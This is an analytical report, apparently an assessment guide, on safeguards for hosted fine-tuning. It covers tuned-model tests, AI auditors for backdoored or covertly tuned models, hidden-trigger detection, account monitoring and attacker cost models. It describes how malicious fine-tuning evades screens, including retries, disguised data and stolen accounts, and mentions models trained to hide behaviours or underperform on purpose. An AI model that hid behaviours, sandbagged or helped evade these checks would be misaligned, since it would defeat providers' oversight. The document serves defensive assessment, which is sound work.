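Microsoft says that when it began selling fine-tuning of GPT-4, it took extra steps, including testing the tuned model, partly to stop people from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. The service simulates a conversation with the tuned model and looks for the same four types of harm as the data screen. Microsoft tests its base models the same way. Its description of the test doesn't include the number of questions or the acceptable rate of harmful answers.

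A separate Microsoft tool, which customers can run on their own applications, shows how a provider can automate such a test. According to Microsoft, one GPT-4o model writes adversarial questions and a second rates the risk of each answer from very low to high.

OpenAI's 13 categories are broader and include propaganda, sensitive data and advice on illicit acts. OpenAI tells customers which categories their model failed and refers them to its published rules on model behaviour for ideas on what to add to the training data. Attackers can use this feedback too, as they can with the data screen. One test appears in customers' logs as refusals_v3, a name that suggests it mainly measures whether the model still refuses.

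A provider also has to test every version of the model that a customer can use. A log posted in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* (2026) shows that OpenAI's service had saved two checkpoints and the finished model before the test began. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and use the partly trained model, but only after a safety evaluation. An assessor should ask whether the same rule covers all the checkpoints from a completed job.

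### Why a dangerous model can pass

Chance affects the test result, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions in a category and blocks any model that gives more than five harmful answers. The test will wrongly block about 21% of models that answer harmfully 4% of the time, and wrongly pass about 18% of models that do so 8% of the time. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 50 harmful answers, these error rates fall to about 5% and less than 0.1%.

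Safety scores vary between training runs, and adding more test questions doesn't remove that variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, which covers 150 checkpoints from two base models and two datasets, reports that fine-tuning makes safety scores less consistent. An attacker whose model narrowly fails might therefore pass by training it again.

A fixed set of questions has a more serious weakness if the model misbehaves only under particular conditions. As a harmless example, suppose someone has trained a travel assistant to recommend one hotel chain, but only to people who mention a certain village. Test questions that never mention the village won't reveal this, no matter how many there are, so the tester has to know or guess the condition.

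Guessing the trigger is difficult because so many conditions are possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists several, including dates, languages, permission to use certain tools, and sequences of messages. Testing them all is impossible, and standard benchmarks consist mostly of common tasks. Li and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-4 that defeated a data screen, the addition of safety examples, a test after training, and a filter on the model's answers.

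Neither provider's test is designed to detect capability training. A model that has become much better at troubleshooting laboratory work, but still refuses openly harmful requests, should pass both. A provider could catch such a model by testing the base and tuned models on the same dangerous skills and checking whether the tuned model scores higher. But a drug company's model might show the same improvement, so the provider would still have to find out who the customer was and what they wanted the model for.

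### An AI auditor with access to the data and both models

Besides giving the tuned model a fixed test, a provider can inspect the customer's training data and query the model as it was before fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues built an AI auditor that uses all of this. The auditor looks for suspicious patterns in the data, works out what might cause the tuned model to misbehave, and tries it. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

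The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with general instructions that didn't describe particular attacks. It could use up to six tools:

- reading individual training examples
- getting summaries of the whole dataset, prepared by a smaller model
- putting the same question to the original and tuned models
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- running the same benchmark under conditions that the auditor suspected would matter
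- writing and running short programs

The team tested it on eight malicious models and five benign ones, all trained through OpenAI's service from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The attacks came from earlier research, and the team confirmed that each one worked before including it. The team chose attacks that were hard to detect, and all of them had got past OpenAI's own checks. Those checks may still catch attacks that are easier to detect.

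The benign models had been trained on general instructions, examples of helpful answers, questions about proteins and disease, Kashmiri text, and insecure code written for teaching. For each set of tools, the team ran 20 separate audits of every model, or 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones. The service would flag any model whose score reached a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign models.

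| Tools available to the auditor | Detection rate at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
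| Data, questions and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark alone, which is closest to the providers' own tests, caught 19.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Reading only the data caught 23.1%, and using all the tools caught 56.2%. Questioning the model without the data was almost useless. Combining the tools helps because the data can reveal the conditions under which the model misbehaves, which the auditor can then test.

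The auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It often explained correctly what an attack was meant to do, which would help a human reviewer. It had the most trouble with an attack whose training data contained no visible sign of its purpose.

The 56.2% detection rate is an average over the eight attacks, and a real attacker won't choose among them at random. Someone who knows which kinds of attack the auditor tends to miss will use one of those, so the rate for that person could be far lower. It could be higher for a novice who copies a well-known method.

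### How reliable is the 1% false positive rate?

The 1% false positive rate comes from 100 audits of only five benign models, so it corresponds to a single false alarm. This helps explain why the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 47.7% to 4.2% when the team added summaries to the adapted benchmark, although at 5% it rose slightly. The auditor still gave most attacks high scores, but it also gave a few benign models very high scores, and avoiding those false alarms required a threshold so high that the auditor missed nearly all the attacks.

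If the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for the true rate. But 20 audits of one model tend to give similar results, so the real uncertainty is greater. At the extreme, if repeat audits always agreed, the study would have only five independent observations. Even with no false alarms among five models, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

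The team also chose the threshold after seeing the scores, which makes the result look better than it would on new jobs. But some of the benign datasets were unusually hard to judge. Most honest customers want something more routine than a model trained on insecure code, so the false positive rate could be lower in ordinary use.

Some of the false alarms had a real basis. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful or coherent. The auditor also gave the protein model high risk scores because it judged that the data contained false medical information. Egler and colleagues add that a strong auditor can jailbreak even a benign model, so a harmful answer doesn't prove that the customer did anything wrong. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports a similar result for three automated methods for recovering a hidden trigger, the word or phrase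 that makes a tampered model misbehave. The methods found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

Combining several audits may reduce false alarms. In one version, a lead auditor read the reports of ten others before investigating the job itself. Using only the data and questions to both models, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, while a single auditor with the same tools caught 5.6%. This improvement looks inexpensive to run, but the false-alarm rate was measured on the same five benign models.

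### Newer ways to inspect a tuned model

Researchers have since tried to get tuned models to describe what they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models to have known habits, such as giving bad advice about fire safety. They then trained one small add-on that made these models describe their habits when asked. The add-on can also be attached to a new model derived from the same base model, even if the new model has learned something quite different.

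The team applied the add-on to nine models covertly trained to help with harmful requests. In each attempt, a program reduced the model's answers to five guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts, and the add-on identified the behaviour at least once in seven of the nine models. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a concerning behaviour, an AI investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool.

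The 57.8% can't be compared with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because Shenoy and colleagues allowed five guesses and did not report how often the method would flag an honest customer's model. They acknowledge a high false positive rate, because the add-on often makes models claim habits they don't have. In a test for models that deliberately underperform, the add-on produced reports of underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did this and 15.8% of answers from models that didn't. A provider could use the reports as leads for an auditor to check, but could not block customers because of them.

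Other methods examine the model's internal activity rather than its answers. *CANARY* (2026) describes one that compares this activity on a set of unlabelled prompts. The model doesn't need to write any answers, so the method could take little compute to run on every job. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another that needs no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But its test used artificial prompts, and a few groups of them were close to the triggers, which may have made detection easier.

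Access to a model's internals doesn't always help. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that two internal measures ranked the tampered task in the top three for all 108 tampered models, but only when the researchers had a clean model trained on the same task for comparison. Measures that compared a tampered model only with its base did worse than a method that used only the models' next-word predictions. A provider could train clean reference models for common tasks, but not for every customer's unusual task.

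Hosted services may have an advantage in detecting hidden triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to identify part of a trigger from the weights without running the model. An attacker who knows about the method and controls the training can defeat it without weakening the attack. Customers of an ordinary hosted service choose the data and a few settings, but the provider runs the training, so they may be unable to defeat the method. The advantage could disappear on a service that lets customers write their own training loop, as Microsoft's Programmed Training does.

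Better auditors don't necessarily catch new attacks. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that stronger AI auditors reading the training data reliably flagged several earlier attacks but almost never flagged a new one.

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have announced that it uses an auditing agent on customers' jobs. Egler and colleagues thought their own agent needed more work before a provider could rely on it. An assessor should therefore not credit a service with a 56.2% detection rate unless the provider confirms that it runs a comparable check.

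### Most flagged jobs would be honest

Even a fairly accurate auditor will mostly flag honest customers if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flagged jobs that are malicious is then

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. An auditor with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs and 999 of the honest ones. Only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be malicious, and it would miss about 44 malicious ones.

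| Malicious jobs | Detection rate | False positive rate | Malicious share of flagged jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 56.2% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56.2% | 0.1% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 56.2% | 1% | 0.6% |

Catching every attack would raise the share of flagged jobs that are malicious to only 9%, whereas cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 36%. The result therefore depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is uncertain. At a rate of 5.4%, about 1% of flagged jobs are malicious, and at 0.03%, about 65% are. The assumption that one in 1,000 of all jobs is malicious is also uncertain, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

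A provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker. It could instead have people review the flagged jobs. If each review takes an hour and costs $100, reviewing all 1,055 would cost about $105,500, or $1.06 for every job on the service. Egler and colleagues put the cost of an audit with the data and questions at about $1, so auditing all 100,000 jobs this way would add at least $100,000, and using the full set of tools would cost more.

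That comes to just over $2 per job, or about $3,700 for each attack flagged. The researchers' own training jobs cost $120 on average, so a provider with similar jobs would spend less than 2% of its training revenue on the checks. The checks would take a larger share of the revenue from small jobs. A job with 50 short examples may cost little more than the audit, and attackers who want to remove refusals may need even less training. A provider that audited only large jobs would miss these attackers.

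Suppose human reviewers recognise 80% of the malicious jobs that reach them and wrongly block 5% of the honest ones. Adding human review would then cut wrongful blocks from 1% of the 99,900 honest customers to 0.05%, or 50 customers, but it would also reduce the number of attacks stopped from 56 to 45 out of 100. Some jobs would need a specialist, since a general reviewer may be no better than the auditor at judging a file about proteins.

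A human reviewer would also need access to the training data, the tuned model and the auditor's notes, at least until the case was closed. Microsoft doesn't store training data for its checks, and it keeps only the verdict from its test of the model. The customer would have to wait during the review, but honest customers might accept a day's delay for one job in 100 more readily than a permanent block.

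### What evidence would justify relying on the test?

A detection rate is useful to an assessor only if it applies to attacks that the provider's test was not built to catch. The auditing agent's instructions were general, but the attacks were already public, and Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data described one type. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* sets a better example by fixing its method in writing, then testing it on triggers designed afterwards and on two model designs it had not used before. *ToxScreen* provides about 800 deliberately tampered models for comparing detectors, but good scores will mean less as developers start using these models to improve their detectors.

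People outside the company should design the new attacks, because staff who built the test are likely to think of the attacks it already covers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to its Inkling model, including FAR.AI, which tested for dangerous skills in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Those organisations tested the model itself, whereas outsiders testing a hosted service would have to submit malicious training jobs as ordinary customers and see which of the tuned models they could use.

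Outside assessors also need to test the service customers use, since it can differ from a research prototype and change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that once produced a passing model later produced a failing one with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Other customers' jobs failed because of internal errors in the test, and the customer in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* asked whether the finished model was usable anyway. Assessors should find out whether the provider withholds the model when the test breaks down, and ask for new results after any major change.

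The number of tests also matters. If outsiders try 20 different attacks and the service stops all of them, the assessor can be 95% confident that it stops at least 86% of similar attacks. If it stops only 11 of the 20, the assessor should expect a determined attacker to get through, especially if the attacker can try again.

The false positive rate is much easier to measure. A provider could run an auditor on 1,000 past jobs from established customers for about $1 each. Roughly 300 honest jobs without a false alarm would be enough to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A few of the past jobs might be malicious, but people could check the ones the auditor flagged.

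Evidence about refusal removal would not carry over to capability training. Egler and colleagues told their auditor to consider whether a model refused harmful requests, how useful its harmful answers were and whether it misbehaved more generally. They didn't tell the auditor to check whether the model had become better at a dangerous task, and none of their eight attacks was meant to teach one. Until outsiders have tried to train dangerous skills into a model through the service, an assessor has no measured detection rate for capability training and should assume that the test stops none of it.

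## Monitoring use, checking identity and revoking accounts

If a malicious model passes every test, the provider may still catch the attacker by monitoring how they use it, and can then withdraw the model or close the account. On plausible figures, replacing closed accounts adds only a few hundred dollars to the price of an attack. Closures hinder an attacker more when they can't easily get another account, or when they need the model for weeks rather than an hour.

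### What the provider can see and do

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the usual monitoring tools. Classifiers score requests and answers, and some can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Staff can also search logs for patterns that the real-time checks missed. Depending on how serious the misuse looks, the provider may block an answer, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or go to the police.

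Microsoft applies its real-time filters to tuned models as well as base models. If its abuse monitoring finds recurring signs of misuse, Microsoft may sample the customer's requests and the model's answers. A language model reviews the sample first, then staff if necessary.

Customers can loosen some of Microsoft's controls. Any customer can adjust the filters' severity thresholds, and Microsoft requires approval only to turn a filter partly or fully off. Approved customers can also opt out of data storage and human review, although automated review may continue. Microsoft considers these requests only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, so a new customer is unlikely to qualify. An attacker who broke into an exempt company's subscription might benefit from its exemption.

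Attackers already use this kind of exemption. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and hid the content by using a zero-data-retention service, which keeps no record of conversations. Anthropic found the platform after its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, which proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible. Investigating one blocked request can therefore reveal a much larger operation.

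Filters are less useful when misuse looks like legitimate work. In two other cases, Anthropic's classifier largely did not block research on venoms and toxins. This was deliberate, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to detect what an expert intends to do with a new compound. Anthropic concluded that it also needs to retain some data and have information about customers and their institutions. Filters would have the same problem with a model that an attacker had trained to troubleshoot laboratory work.

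### Who can get an account

OpenAI may ask for business documents, an identity document or both before a customer can use certain products and models, according to its *API Organization Verification*. The identity document must be a government-issued original, and OpenAI may compare it with a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organisation. The rule was looser in April 2025, when one document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Phone checks are looser still, since one number can verify three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*.

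Customers who fail OpenAI's verification keep the access they already had. Anthropic is stricter when it suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country. It can demand identification and ban the account if the customer fails the check. TechRadar reported that Anthropic also asks for a passport or driving licence before customers can use "certain capabilities". A contractor, Persona, collects the document and a selfie, and Anthropic can consult both when it reviews an appeal.

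Providers offer some products only to customers they have vetted. Anthropic does not release its Mythos models to the general public and argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. Microsoft similarly requires approval for fine-tuning GPT-5.

| Provider | Identity checks | Restricted access | Does monitoring cover tuned models? |
|---|---|---|---|
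| OpenAI | Business or identity documents for some products and models | Fine-tuning open only to existing customers | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Identity document and selfie for some capabilities, or on suspicion | Mythos models | Unconfirmed for Claude models tuned through Amazon |
| Microsoft | No registration form for most models | Approval needed for GPT-5 training and some models | Yes, unless the customer has an exemption |
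| Google | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

An assessor should ask about the unconfirmed entries before relying on them. For a Claude model tuned through Amazon, this includes asking whether Amazon or Anthropic would investigate suspicious use.

A provider that knows who a customer is must still decide whether to serve them. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 台灣產經新聞網. All three parent companies were on a US Defense Department list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal.

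Criminals can also use a real person's identity. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that sent victims to fake verification pages. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the group captured their documents and the verified session.

One account may also serve many people. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach to each request a code that identifies the end user without naming them, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one person. But the codes are optional, and a reseller that wants to hide its customers could leave them out or make them up.

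### What repeated attempts cost

Suppose an attacker submits fine-tuning jobs until one passes the provider's checks. Let c be the price of a job, q the chance that it passes, r the chance that a failed job closes the account, and a the cost of replacing a closed account. The attacker needs 1/q jobs on average. One of them passes, so the average number of failures is 1/q − 1, or (1 − q)/q. Every job costs c, and each failure adds r·a on average:

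expected cost of one success = c/q + r·a·(1 − q)/q

For example, suppose a job costs $50 and the provider's checks match the auditing agent's 56.2% detection rate, so q = 0.438. Suppose also that every failure closes the account (r = 1) and a replacement costs $200, which is an invented figure. On average, the attacker needs 2.28 jobs ($114) and 1.28 replacement accounts ($257), for a total of about $370.

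Each replacement account would have to cost about $780,000 for the total to reach $1 million, the bottom of the seven-figure range that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. Even if better checks caught 99% of malicious jobs and everything else stayed the same, the expected cost would be only $24,800.

The formula leaves out the cost of finding a method and preparing the data, which could easily exceed $370. It also assumes that the attacker already has one account and pays for every job. On Microsoft's service, where rejected jobs are free, the attacker would pay for one job and 1.28 accounts, or about $307.

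The delay caused by account closures can matter more than the money they cost an attacker. If the provider takes four weeks to approve a replacement account, an average of 1.28 closures delays the attacker by about five weeks. An attacker who wants to act within a month may then run out of time after spending almost no money.

The value of r is probably well below 1, because a provider that closed an account after every failed job would expel many honest customers. Penalties for misusing a running model also come in steps. According to a Microsoft notice quoted in the support thread *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, Microsoft first slows the customer's requests and gives them 24 hours to fix the problem, then suspends the resource, then suspends the whole subscription. Some blocks are temporary. A moderator on Microsoft's forum told Le (2026), who had complained about losing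 access, that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the resource over unusual behaviour. If only one failed job in five closes the account, the expected cost in the example drops from $370 to $165.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula also assumes that every job has the same chance of passing, whatever happened to earlier ones. This is unrealistic if the attacker keeps disguising the training data the same way, because a check that catches it once will probably catch it again.

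Suppose half of all disguises pass 80% of the time and the other half pass 7.6% of the time, which keeps the average at 43.8%. An attacker who picks one at random and sticks with it needs 7.2 jobs on average instead of 2.28, and the expected cost rises from $370 to about $1,600. An attacker who knows which disguises work better pays only about $110. If each disguise either always passes or never does, more accounts don't help an attacker who sticks with a disguise that never passes.

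Attempts also stop being independent if the provider can tell that several accounts belong to one attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company linked accounts that were secretly collecting Claude's answers to train other models (distillation). Some accounts shared payment methods, had identical patterns of use and coordinated their timing. A single request could look harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A provider could look for similar links between fine-tuning jobs, such as two new customers uploading nearly the same file.

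Let e be the chance that a failure shuts the attacker out for good, either because the provider recognises them from then on or because they can't get another account. Each job then has three possible outcomes: it passes, with probability q; it fails and shuts the attacker out, with probability e(1 − q); or it fails and the attacker tries again. The chance of ever succeeding is

q / (q + e(1 − q))

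| Chance that a failure shuts the attacker out | Checks pass 43.8% of malicious jobs | Checks pass 5% | Checks pass 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 34% | 9% |
| 50% | 61% | 10% | 2% |
| 100% | 44% | 5% | 1% |

If attackers can always come back, even a very good check only delays them. If the check is poor, 44% of attackers succeed even when they are shut out after their first failure. Combining a good check with exclusion works much better. If the check passes 5% of malicious jobs and each failure carries a 50% chance of permanent exclusion, about 10% of attackers would eventually succeed.

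### How hard it is to replace an account

The distillation campaigns provide the best public evidence on how scarce accounts are. The figures below are all Anthropic's. The Alibaba figures come from a letter to two US senators that 台灣產經新聞網 reported on.

| Companies that Anthropic blames | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
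| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June 2026 | About 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Moonshot | Ten days in 2026 | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |

Ordinary accounts can't be expensive. Companies that resell access to Claude ran much of this traffic, and one of them managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At $780,000 each, those accounts would have cost $15.6 billion. Even $200 each would have come to $4 million, so that invented figure may be too high for accounts bought in bulk. The resellers serve many customers, so a small attacker can rent access without building a network. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, and it has tightened verification on those routes.

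However, these accounts only had to send requests to Claude. An account that can train a model may be much harder to replace. A new OpenAI account can't be used for fine-tuning, because OpenAI accepts jobs only from existing fine-tuning customers, and applicants for GPT-5 training need Microsoft's approval. Setting up a convincing company with a business history could take months.

The attacker could steal a suitable account instead. Red Canary, a security company, lists what an intruder can do inside a customer's Azure OpenAI resource, including uploading training data, creating fine-tuning jobs and deploying models. Criminals already look for this kind of access. Anthropic describes one who stole a company's AI credentials, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Using a stolen account also helps hide the attacker, because the activity appears under the owner's name and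 any identity check the provider made was of the owner.

The same criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. This is only one case, but it suggests that a model limited to a short list of approved users is harder to access than a public service.

Losing an account also does more damage to someone who has tuned a model than to someone using a standard one. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts with access to the same Claude models. A customer who loses a fine-tuning account normally loses the tuned model too, and has to get another fine-tuning job past the checks. Microsoft's customers can avoid this by copying checkpoints to a second subscription in advance, unless Microsoft also finds and closes that one.

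### How long an attacker can keep using the model

In some of Anthropic's cases, misuse continued for weeks. Members of one criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political hacker worked for a month using only stolen keys. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks from an unsupported region, though Anthropic's safeguards had limited the work to its weakest models.

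These cases don't establish a typical detection time. Anthropic chose them as the most notable it had found, so they leave out misuse it stopped on the first day and misuse it never noticed. They also concern ordinary Claude models, and a provider could watch tuned models more closely because there are fewer of them, or less closely if their owners have opted out of storage.

The longer an attack takes, the more likely the provider is to close the account before it finishes. As a rough calculation, if the provider has a 5% chance each day of finding the misuse and closing the account, the attacker has about 20 days on average. The chance that the account is still open is 99.8% after an hour, 21% after 30 days and 1% after 90 days.

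An hour may be enough for someone who wants one harmful answer. In one of Anthropic's cases, a reseller's customer used Claude to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The reseller's account had a random email address and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Only a real-time filter can keep such an attacker from getting the answer, because closing the account afterwards just stops later requests.

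In a longer project, the attacker has to start again each time an account is closed. With a 5% chance of closure each day, a 90-day campaign would involve about 4.5 closures. Each one costs $200 for a new account plus an average of $370 to get another tuned model, or about $2,600 in total. That is still very little money, but the attacker must find several accounts and get a model past the checks each time. If accounts are scarce or the provider recognises the training data, the campaign may end at the first closure.

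In cyberattacks, revoking accounts is more likely to limit the number of victims than to protect the first one. The criminal groups in Anthropic's cases attacked many victims over weeks, so closing their accounts probably spared some organisations. But a single break-in can be very quick. One group went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Several groups also kept their target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, so they could have resumed with another account.

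An investigation can also expose the people behind an account. Anthropic traced some distillation accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and identified two members of a hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic passes information to the authorities when it considers this appropriate. The risk of exposure may matter little to attackers with state backing. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

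A provider could test its monitoring by hiring outsiders to misuse tuned models without telling the monitoring team. It should record how long each account stays open, how much help the testers get before it closes, and whether they can return with the same training data. If most testers get what they need on the first day, closing accounts after an average of 20 days, or even two, would do little to stop that kind of attack.

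## Setting the budget for a particular model

An assessor can turn test results for the restrictions into an attacker budget in seven steps:

1. Name the harm and the attacker.
2. Write down what that attacker could use if the weights were public.
3. List all the access that people will have to the model while it is on sale.
4. Set separate figures for capability training and refusal removal, and lower each only as far as tests of the restrictions support.
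5. Check whether several restrictions could fail together.
6. Compare the result with what the attacker could do by stealing the weights or using another model.
7. Record which events would reopen the assessment.

### The harm and the attacker

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends writing a threat profile for each kind of misuse. The profile covers the attacker, the chain of tasks they must complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. A group planning an attack with a known pathogen needs advice, but it also needs materials and a laboratory, which fine-tuning does not supply. The assessor can therefore concentrate on the tasks where better advice would make a difference.

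If the attacker is a state, the assessor should use at least the open-weight budget, however strict the fine-tuning service is. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding a model's dangerous capabilities. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, which may also be able to steal the weights.

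The examples below use an invented group of five people with no state backing: four science graduates and an engineer who has fine-tuned models before. They have six months to get a working model and $1 million to train it. That amount is the bottom of OpenAI's range for gpt-oss and is enough for 500,000 hours on H100 chips. With help from other AI models, the group could prepare 50,000 training examples.

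Skill may go out of date faster than any other entry. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state-backed hacking operations from individuals. An assessor deciding what five people can do should assume they can use the best models on sale to write code and prepare data.

### Access over the whole period of release

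The budget has to cover the most access anyone will have before the next assessment. Suppose a provider launches a model in January without fine-tuning, then adds supervised fine-tuning in April and reinforcement fine-tuning in September. A capability-training budget of zero is correct only until April. The provider can assess the model in January as if both kinds of fine-tuning were already available, or repeat the assessment before adding each one.

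The list should include people who are not customers. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they never reached the weights, but a list of Mythos Preview's approved users would not have included them.

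### Three illustrative budgets

The three cases in the table are invented, as are their limits and test results.

The first is a closed model that no company offers for fine-tuning.

The second is a hosted model with supervised fine-tuning and four restrictions: a limit on training, a data screen, a test of the tuned model, and monitoring backed by identity checks and account closures. Customers can train a model on at most 20,000 examples, with three passes through the data. The provider counts every job that contributed to the model and doesn't let customers move tuned models between accounts. Training costs $25 per million tokens.

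The third is a hosted model that offers reinforcement fine-tuning to approved businesses. Approval takes two months. Training costs $100 an hour, OpenAI's former price for o4-mini, and customers can run only one job at a time on a given model.

Both services close an account after two failed jobs. Their providers hired outside teams to pose as attackers for six months. No team got more than three accounts on the supervised service, or more than one business approved on the reinforcement service.

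| Resource and starting figure | Closed model, no fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning, four restrictions | Reinforcement fine-tuning, approved businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for capability training: $1 million | $0, because nobody sells training | $750, the price of the most training a customer can buy | $292,000, the price of four months of continuous training |
| Computing power: 500,000 H100 hours | None, because the group has no weights to train | Enough for 30 million tokens (20,000 examples of 500 tokens, three passes) | 2,920 hours of the provider's training time, because jobs on one model can't run in parallel |
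| Data: 50,000 examples | None, because there is no service to upload them to | 20,000 examples, the limit for one model | 50,000 examples, because the service accepts that many and the group can prepare them while awaiting approval |
| Skill: one experienced engineer | One engineer, who can still write prompts and connect tools | One engineer, because the checks make the work harder but leave the group's skill unchanged | One engineer plus the provider's training software, which does work the group might not manage alone |
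| Time: six months | Six months, for prompting only | Six months, because accounts open within days | Four months, because approval takes two |
| Attempts at refusal removal: unlimited | No jobs, though the group can still try jailbreaks | Six jobs, from three accounts with two failures each | Two jobs, from one account with two failures |
| Version to test for capability | Helpful-only model | Helpful-only model after the most damaging training that 20,000 examples allow | Helpful-only model after up to 2,920 hours of reinforcement training |

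The reduced budgets apply only to capability training. The group still has $1 million for removing refusals, far more than any published attack on a hosted service has cost. Its chance of success therefore depends mainly on how many attempts it gets.

Of the three services, the one with the strictest vetting allows the group the largest training budget. Getting approved leaves the group less time and fewer attempts, but an approved business can buy nearly 400 times as much training, measured by price, as a customer of the supervised service. Vetting customers is a poor substitute for limiting how much training each one can buy, unless tests show that attackers rarely get approved.

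The four-month figure also holds only if the group applies for its own account. If it could take over an approved company's account on the first day, it would have the full six months and could spend $438,000. The provider could test this by asking a few customers for permission to try taking over their accounts. Without such a test, the assessor should assume six months.

Testing the reinforcement service is harder than testing the others, because few providers would delay a launch for a four-month training run. A provider with more hardware may be able to do the same training faster. Other providers can run a shorter job and check whether the model's scores are still rising at the end. If they are, the final score understates what the group could achieve, and the assessor needs to add a margin. Barnett and Thiergart point out that any capability test gives only a lower bound, since further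 training or better tools might improve the same model's performance.

### Whether the checks fail together

Testing each check alone doesn't show how many attacks would get past all of them. Suppose the supervised service's data screen, test of the tuned model and monitoring each miss 20% of disguised attacks. If the same attacks fool all three, 20% succeed. Multiplying the three rates gives only 0.8%, but that assumes an attack that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

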